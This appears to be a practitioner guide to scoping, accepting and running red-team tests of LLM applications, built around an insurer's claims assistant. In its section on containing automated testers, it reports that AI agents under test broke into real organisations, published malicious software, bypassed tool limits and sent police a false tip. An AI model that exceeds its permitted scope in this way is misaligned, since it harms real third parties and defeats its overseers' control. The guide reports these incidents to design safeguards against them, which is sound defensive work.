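NCSC has the clearest published rule. If a client asks for a test that the provider knows won't help the client understand its weaknesses, the provider must explain why and suggest an alternative. The standard gives the example of a test at the wrong stage of a project. If the client insists, the provider may go ahead but must record its advice and the client's decision in the report.

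Private firms say similar things in less detail. In *Just Send Me a Quote and We'll See*, Metula (2025), who runs a testing firm, describes refusing to quote a price to a prospective client who wanted one before saying what the systems did. Metula argues that without a scope, either the firm pads the price to cover the unknown, or it cuts the work to fit the price and leaves the hard parts untested. The firm also promises on its website to tell clients if they don't need a penetration test yet. Langston, a practitioner interviewed by MSSP Alert, thinks many penetration tests are premature. Clients ask for one because an insurer or a competitor has prompted them, when they would learn more from a basic risk assessment.

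Other firms offer an easier test instead of refusing. Bishop Fox suggests that a company with basic defences begin with an "assumed breach", in which the testers start inside the network, and leaves full black-box work to mature companies. TrustedSec's *Red Team Engagement Guide* sets a higher standard, under which a client should already have run several joint exercises between attackers and defenders. Both firms are describing tests of a company's defenders, so a client with a chatbot does not need to meet these standards, but can still start with a smaller test.

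Auditors of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) are firmer about timing. Consensys Diligence's *How to Prepare for a Smart Contract Audit* (2019) tells clients to finish development first, because changing the code mid-audit wastes the time auditors spent on the old version and may force them to rethink the threats. OpenZeppelin's *A Comprehensive Smart Contract Audit Readiness Guide* also warns against bringing auditors in too early, and finds that audits are most productive when developers have already tested and documented the code. Runtime Verification's *Audit Readiness Guide* asks clients to stop adding features at least two days before the audit.

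Not everyone in that trade agrees. Nethermind's *You Think You're Ready For Your Audit?* says the only real requirement is code to review, and that preparation just helps auditors spend less time getting oriented. Nethermind still wants clients to prepare, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Smart contracts are often hard to change after release, so it makes sense to audit the final version. An LLM application keeps changing, so a provider that demanded a complete freeze would never start. But two days' notice of a new tool would not give the provider enough time to redo the inventory.

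Providers' practice may differ from their stated policy. A former consultant, writing for the security newsletter tl;dr sec, was astounded by how many clients spent thousands of dollars after the kickoff while testers waited for access or documents. Those providers apparently billed for the waiting time when they could have postponed the start.

No published study appears to examine how often providers decline or postpone tests of LLM applications, or what happens to the clients afterwards. Nearly all the available statements come from firms' own websites, where a promise to turn away unsuitable work also serves as advertising. A client can at least ask a provider to describe the last job it turned down. Programmes that screen applicants, such as Singapore's sandbox, could help by publishing how many they reject and why.

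### Rules for accepting an audit

Financial auditors have had to decide which work to accept for much longer than red teams have, and two of their standards let a firm accept work "only when" certain preconditions hold. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 210* (2022) applies to audits of a company's accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) applies to assurance on other subjects, such as a company's sustainability report.

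| Gate for an LLM test | Nearest audit rule |
|---|---|
| Lawful permission | None needed in the same form, since UK company law gives auditors a right to information |
| Access | Management must agree to supply all relevant records and unrestricted access to staff |
| System owner | Management must accept responsibility for the accounts and for the internal controls behind them |
| Provider | The team must be competent, and the firm must have no reason to doubt its independence |

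If management won't accept its responsibilities, the auditor must refuse the audit unless the law requires it to go ahead. The auditor must also refuse if management restricts the work so much that the auditor expects to be unable to give an opinion. A tester can apply the same rule. If the insurer wants to know whether customers can obtain false refunds but excludes the payment service from testing, the test can't answer the question. The $20,000 test avoids this problem as long as the report draws conclusions only about refunds and planted documents.

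IAASB adds a "rational purpose" to the preconditions, which for an LLM test would mean that some result could change what the client does. The criteria for judging the subject must also be suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. This requirement would be hard to meet when certifying that the claims assistant is "secure", because testers have no agreed criteria for that. Testing whether a policyholder can obtain a refund on another customer's claim would easily meet it.

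When a precondition is missing and the client can't supply it, the firm must not accept the job as an assurance engagement or mention the standard in its report, but it can still do other work, such as consulting. Providers of LLM tests could adopt the same rule about labels now. For example, a provider could sell the insurer a week of checking settings and permissions on the condition that nobody presents it to customers as a red-team assessment.

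After accepting an engagement, a firm may also discover that a precondition is missing. IAASB then requires the firm to discuss the problem with the client and decide whether they can resolve it, whether to continue, and what to put in the report. If the claims assistant's owner resigns in the second week of testing, the provider could reasonably follow the same steps.

The comparison with auditors is limited because a red team's refusal puts less pressure on the client. A company that must by law have an audit can't go without one, but a client that a red team turns away can still launch immediately.

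### Who gains when the provider accepts

A provider that talks the insurer out of a ten-day test of the information bot gives up $15,000 and may have spent half a day on unpaid scoping calls. If it accepts, it gets the money, and the client gets a report that looks much like any other. Accepting bad work risks embarrassment if a breach soon follows a clean report, but that is less certain than the fee.

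Audit standards haven't removed the temptation to accept a client's narrow scope. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's 2019 article *The New Rational Purpose Requirement* describes firms that check companies' sustainability reports, with the companies' managers choosing what the firms examine. According to research the article cites, the firms were wary of pressing for a wider scope because clients might go to a less scrupulous competitor. The rational-purpose rule, in effect since December 2015, requires firms to consider what the client has excluded and why, yet more than three years later practice had not changed as expected. South Africa's regulator decided to issue more detailed guidance and gave firms two years to prepare for it. A promise on a testing firm's website deserves less trust than this rule, which changed little in three years even with a profession behind it.

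The article interprets the rule as banning a firm from accepting work when it suspects that the scope leaves out relevant information. But the quoted text only requires the firm to look at the exclusions and the reasons for them. This looser reading may help explain why so little changed.

Clients have their own reasons to prefer an easy test. *We Don't Need a Pentest. You Won't Find Anything*, from Metula's firm AppSec Labs, describes a client that needed a report for one of its customers, hired a generic vendor and boasted a month later that the vendor had found nothing. In *Apples, Pears, and Oranges*, TrustedSec complains that many firms rush scoping and push clients into predefined packages. Both accounts come from sellers criticising their competitors, so they are weak evidence of how common these practices are. The incentive is still plausible, because a customer who only asks whether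 a test took place can't tell a lenient tester from a strict one.

If two providers tell the insurer to defer and a third accepts the job, the insurer can still truthfully show its customers a report. NCSC's rule about recording advice would not reveal the earlier advice to defer, because the two firms that refused never wrote a report. The rule works better when a single provider objects and then goes ahead, especially since the provider's contract must allow it to send NCSC a copy of the report. Changing providers doesn't prove bad faith, since the first firm may have been fully booked or may have wanted a larger job than the insurer needed.

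Several arrangements reduce the problem but don't remove it. The insurer can pay for the two days of scoping separately, so the provider loses less by advising against the test. For a large system, the insurer can tell the scoping firm that another firm will do the testing. The second firm then has to learn the system from scratch, which might add a day or two and would be wasteful on a 13-day job. A customer who plans to rely on the report can ask what the scope left out and whether any provider advised waiting.

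Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a more thorough remedy, in which frontier model developers would pay into a common fund for assessments. Such a fund is easier to organise among a handful of model developers than among thousands of companies with chatbots. Insurers that buy similar claims assistants could perhaps set one up through their trade body.

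### Clients that fail the screen

These screening criteria would stop a provider from testing a company with no system owner, no staging copy and no record of what its application can reach, even though such a company is more likely than most to have serious flaws. Prepared clients would get most of the testing, and the unprepared company may launch anyway, leaving its customers to bear the risk.

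A test would do these clients little good, because a list of flaws that nobody fixes protects no one and becomes dangerous if it leaks. Langston goes too far in arguing that a company learns nothing new from a penetration test if it hasn't yet done the basic work, since seeing a working attack sometimes persuades a director to appoint the missing owner. But a tester can often achieve this for much less than a full engagement costs.

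A short design review is usually the best substitute. For $3,000, one tester could spend two days reading the claims assistant's diagrams, tool definitions and permission checks, and then write a page about the worst problems. The tester attacks nothing, so the review needs no staging copy and no consent from the model supplier. It would show whether the payment service accepts whatever customer number the model supplies. It would probably miss a debugging page left open on the live server, so it makes sense to add an hour for checking the server's settings.

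A free first assessment may be enough for clients whose only obstacle is money. 0DIN's *Find out what an attacker could make your AI agent do* offers one for a single agent or workflow, with Mozilla's backing. 0DIN asks for a way to reach the agent, usually a web address and a login, and recommends testing a copy. It reports the evidence and the steps to reproduce each attack, and explains the findings to clients that have no red team of their own. 0DIN still runs nothing until the client confirms that it may test the agent. The offer presumably also helps 0DIN win paying customers, so a client should decide beforehand what would justify a larger purchase.

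Public programmes can help with the cost and the search for a tester. In Singapore's sandbox, AI Verify Foundation gives free guidance and introductions, and as of its July 2025 criteria it was working towards paying part of the testers' fees. One condition for this money would be testing in Singapore. To enter the sandbox, however, an application must add something new to what the foundation already knows, as the foundation's entry in the OECD's policy database confirms. An ordinary support chatbot from an unprepared company could easily fail to qualify. In Britain, ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* reports that a government AI Assurance Innovation Fund was due to take its first applications in spring 2026. The fund is for new methods of assurance, so an individual client would benefit only if somebody chose its product for a pilot.

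None of these schemes can supply a system owner, so the sponsor should appoint one before accepting a free or subsidised test. A company that has an owner and lacks only the money for a provider is in a much better position, because it can act on the findings.

Deferral is also riskier when the application is already live. If customers are using the old claims assistant while the insurer plans the rewrite, waiting until March leaves them exposed for months. In the meantime, the insurer should send every refund to a handler and have somebody do the two-browser check that week. If the provider has already noticed a serious flaw in the diagrams, it should tell the sponsor in writing on the day it turns down the work.

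## Writing the scope down and changing it during the work

Once the insurer decides to proceed, it works with the provider to write the scope into the statement of work and the rules of engagement. The rules should be short because testers will consult them in a hurry, possibly at night.

### What each document contains

The statement of work needs:

- the question the test has to answer, and the decision that depends on it
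- the components and attack routes in scope, with person-days for each
- the exclusions, each with a reason
- the definition of a finding
- dates, price, and who pays for model usage and waiting time
- the report, any shorter version for customers, and the retest
- the way to change any of this

The rules of engagement need:

- the systems, testers, accounts and dates that the written permission covers
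- permitted hours and methods, with separate limits for automated attacks
- how testers store and delete data
- stop conditions, and phone numbers for two people on each side
- deadlines for reporting a serious flaw or an accident
- the clean-up afterwards, including closing accounts and removing planted files

cph-sec warns against vague boundaries such as "everything connected to X". For the claims assistant, that phrase would take in the payment processor and the model supplier, whose systems the insurer can't authorise anyone to attack. An item in scope might instead read:

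> Testers may try to make the claims assistant in staging pay a refund that the policy does not allow. They may use chat messages and documents from the two fictional policyholder accounts, and may call the staging payment service directly. An attack succeeds when the staging payment database records the refund.

An exclusion should give its reason, so that a later reader can tell whether it still applies:

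> Instructions hidden in photographs are out of scope because the company that supplies the image reader has not agreed to the test. Testers will upload only ordinary photographs. The report will list this route as untested.

A stop condition should be something a tester can recognise without having to judge how serious it is:

> Testers will immediately stop all automated attacks if a test reaches a person or system not on the agreed list, or if a real customer's record appears. They will phone the halting contact within 15 minutes and restart only with the contact's written agreement.

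The sample rules in cph-sec's handbook also require testers to report a critical flaw within an hour and then pause until the client responds. Pausing all testing is sensible on a live product, but in staging it could leave two testers idle at $3,000 a day while somebody looks for the system owner, so it is better to pause only the affected route there.

### What counts as a finding

Without an agreed definition, the two sides will probably argue about the first attack that works only once. OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report how often an attack succeeded instead of a single pass or fail. The insurer's definition could read:

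> A finding is an attack that produces a listed outcome at least once, with a trace or database record as proof. After the first success, testers will repeat the attack 20 times in fresh conversations and report how many attempts succeeded. Severity depends mainly on the outcome.

The 20 repeats don't include the first success because testers may have tried sixty versions before one worked. Counting that attempt would overstate the success rate.

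The definition also doesn't require any of the 20 attempts to succeed. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so a client that insisted on a repeat success would often reject a real flaw. A fraudster making the same 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one refund. The OWASP AI Exchange likewise advises against dismissing a very harmful outcome just because testers seldom saw it.

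The listed outcomes are the four harms from the inventory, plus any other case in which someone uses permissions they should not have. The last item allows for flaws nobody predicted. Attacks that only change the assistant's wording can go in an appendix.

For severity, OWASP AI Exchange suggests considering how much an agent can do alone, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. Applied to the claims assistant, that might give:

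| Severity | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A customer can open other customers' medical letters | Nobody can undo a disclosure, and the attacker can repeat it |
| High | A forged invoice gets a $500 refund | The money may be gone, but the limit caps each loss |
| Medium | A planted instruction stays in the claim notes and distorts later summaries | The effect lasts, but a handler can delete the note |
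| Low | The assistant reveals its system prompt | The prompt gives no access to money or records |

A low success rate should reduce the severity only if the attacker can't easily try again. For example, a dishonest garage gets one attempt for each customer who uploads its invoice, but a policyholder can keep trying in the chat box.

### Recording the model and its settings

Testers should save the following automatically for every attempt, including failures:

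- the time and the application's version number
- the model version that the supplier's API reports
- the settings sent with the request, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is
- the system prompt, tool definitions and filter settings
- the retrieved documents and the assistant's notes
- the exact message or file that the testers sent

The written scope should identify the exact model version, because a supplier can reassign a name ending in "latest" to a new model. The developer should also check on the first and last days of testing that the staging copy still matches the live product.

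The insurer should keep a working copy of the old application so that testers can tell at the retest whether a repair or the supplier's model update stopped an attack. If an attack that succeeded in six of 20 attempts now fails after both the application and the model have changed, testers can run it against the old copy with the new model. If it still works about 30% of the time there, the developers' change stopped it. If it fails there too, the supplier's update probably stopped it, and another update could let it work again.

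The contract can also set the number of replays. Dividing 3 by the original success rate gives about the number needed for 95% confidence. An attack that worked 30% of the time needs ten replays, and one that worked 5% of the time needs 60. These rates are estimates, so a few extra replays are worthwhile. Fixes in ordinary code, such as a payment service that now rejects the wrong customer number, need only a few direct calls to test.

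### Containing automated testers

A provider that uses AI agents to attack the application also has to keep those agents within the scope. Anthropic's 2026 reports on tests of its own models show how that can fail.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing firm. Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's machines and find a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left access open. The prompt also contained no limits on where to look. Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed.

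One invented company had the same name as a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the third, Claude again couldn't reach its target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Claude stopped after concluding that the company was real.

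Agents also strayed in the AI Security Institute's tests with live internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

In these exercises, the models ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's public products, so the failure rates don't transfer to a provider using an ordinary model. But Anthropic's next account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, also covers more routine work. It lists four kinds of behaviour: Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that a token or fee was meant to protect, and used URL-shortening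 services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site and sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to them.

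Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28. The police say Anthropic told them on October 7, while Anthropic says it was October 8. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Going by the date the police gave, the delay was 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72. A contract that required notice within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by only about eight days. The provider therefore needs a deadline for checking its logs as well as one for reporting what it finds.

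Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Several of these practices would suit an automated test of the claims assistant, although they are not meant for ordinary customers. The wording and deadlines below are illustrative.

| Clause | Wording for the claims assistant | Failure it addresses |
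|---|---|---|
| Network limits | The testing agent may connect only to the staging copy, the model supplier's API and the provider's collection server. The network blocks everything else, and a tester checks the block before each run. | Both companies wrongly believed that the exercise had no internet access |
| Dummy accounts | The agent uses only the listed fictional customers, garages and addresses. A tester checks that no invented name belongs to a real business. | A fictional target shared its name with a real company |
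| Missing target | If the staging copy stops responding, the agent stops too. | Claude looked for other targets when it couldn't reach the intended one |
| Live monitoring | A monitor that has the written scope ends any run that leaves it and alerts the tester on duty. A person also reviews the network log every working day. | Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip |
| Notification | The provider phones the insurer within an hour of learning that a test has affected an outsider. The insurer notifies the outsider within 24 hours. | The police learned of the tip nine days after Anthropic did |

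In the invoice attack, the provider's collection server stands in for the dishonest garage's server. The staging copy also needs network limits. The claims assistant might e-mail a real garage during an attack, so the insurer should redirect all of the assistant's outgoing mail to a test mailbox.

A network block is safer than relying on the agent's instructions. In July, Anthropic thought Claude probably would have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained the scope. In a later analysis, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions. The edit changed the evidence about the model's surroundings, so the result doesn't show that stating the scope clearly is useless. Anthropic still recommends doing so, and phrasing the scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead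 of a claim about the environment that might be false.

The Philadelphia case is a good reason to list permitted actions instead of forbidden ones. Whoever wrote Claude's instructions had thought of five kinds of harmful action and missed a sixth. With a list of permitted actions, an omission usually stops the agent from doing something useful, and a tester can add the missing action the next morning.

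Anthropic says it shared the Philadelphia finding as soon as its technical review was complete. The insurer's first notice to an outsider shouldn't wait for a review, because it only needs to state what happened, when it happened, and whom to call.

### When the scope has to change

Even a carefully written scope may stop fitting the work. The insurer and the provider can then add days and money, swap one part of the test for another, pause, or end the test and pay for the work done so far. Agreeing in advance on which events reopen the scope helps them avoid arguing about it while the testers wait.

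| Event | Extend | Swap | Pause | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access is missing on the agreed day | Add the lost days at the client's expense | Test what is reachable and drop the rest | No important route is reachable | The client can't give a new date |
| Developers add a tool | Add days for its routes | Drop a less harmful route | Nobody has settled the tool's permissions | The tool is part of a complete redesign |
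| The supplier changes the model | Add days to replay and revise attacks | Take days from untested routes | Another change is due within days | The client decides to use a different model and test it later |
| Testers find a critical flaw early | Add a retest during the fieldwork | Move the remaining days to other routes | Developers need to repair it before testers can go further | The client drops the feature and nothing else in scope matters |

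For the claims assistant, the access deadline should be about a week before the testers start, so that the provider can still give them other work if access is late. If only the handler's account is missing when they begin, they can start by testing refunds from the policyholder accounts. If the handler's account still hasn't arrived halfway through the fieldwork, they should cut back the tests of the handler's screen and record what they left out.

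When testers find a critical flaw early, the time left for that target should usually go to another one. Suppose that after two of the five person-days set aside for the refund tool, testers show that the payment service pays refunds on other customers' claims. Three more days would mostly produce more ways to exploit the same fault. The insurer can spend those days on testing planted documents instead, while the developers repair a separate copy of the payment service. The retest will then need extra time, because testers won't have tried splitting one large claim into several small ones. If the live product has the same flaw, the system owner should switch off its refund tool that day, without waiting for the report.

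cph-sec recommends a formal amendment for every change of scope. Half a page is enough if it gives the reason, the days added or removed, and the routes that will now go untested. The people who signed the original permission should sign it, since a new tool may connect to a system that the permission doesn't cover. The contract also needs a default for when nobody replies. If the insurer hasn't decided within one working day, for example, the testers continue with the old scope and list the new tool as untested.

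### Listing what nobody tested

If a report lists only flaws, readers may assume that everything else passed. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to agree on minimum coverage in advance and to report untested categories, because "coverage gaps are findings". It applies the same rule to retrieval systems, where an untested way of adding documents counts as a finding.

A gap recorded as a finding gets a number, an owner and a follow-up at the retest, which a gap described only in a paragraph on scope does not. The insurer also can't truthfully claim to have resolved every finding until someone has tested the photographs or the system owner has accepted the risk.

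The rule needs a limit, since the number of things nobody tested is endless. The inventory provides one. For each part of the claims assistant that was in the inventory or joined it during the work, the report can compare the plan with what happened. After the changes described above, the comparison might look like this:

| Part | Days planned | Days spent | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of customers' data | 4 | 4 | No known gaps |
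| Planted documents | 3 | 6 | Instructions hidden in photographs |
| Refund tool | 5 | 2 | Split claims |
| Surrounding software | 4 | 4 | Most of the handler's screen, because the account arrived late |

The total is still 16 days, so an invoice alone would give no sign that the scope had changed.

People outside the insurer can easily miss what the test excluded. Suppose a broker wants to offer the claims assistant to its own customers and asks for proof of testing. The sales team sends a two-page summary, accurately stating that an outside firm tested the assistant and that the developers have fixed every critical flaw. But the exclusion of photographs appears only on page 30 of the full report. The broker notes that the product has passed an external test and may tell its customers so, and they have even less chance of learning what the testers left out.

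The provider should therefore write the summary itself and put the same statement on the first page of every version:

> Two testers spent 16 person-days attacking version 2.3 of the claims assistant in staging between May 3 and May 12. They did not test split claims, most of the handler's screen, or instructions hidden in photographs. The results may not apply after a change to the model, tools or permissions.

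The statement of work can bar the insurer from sharing any part of the report without this statement. It can also allow the provider to confirm to anyone who received a copy that the copy is genuine and complete. Without that permission, the provider's duty of confidentiality would probably prevent it from answering the broker.
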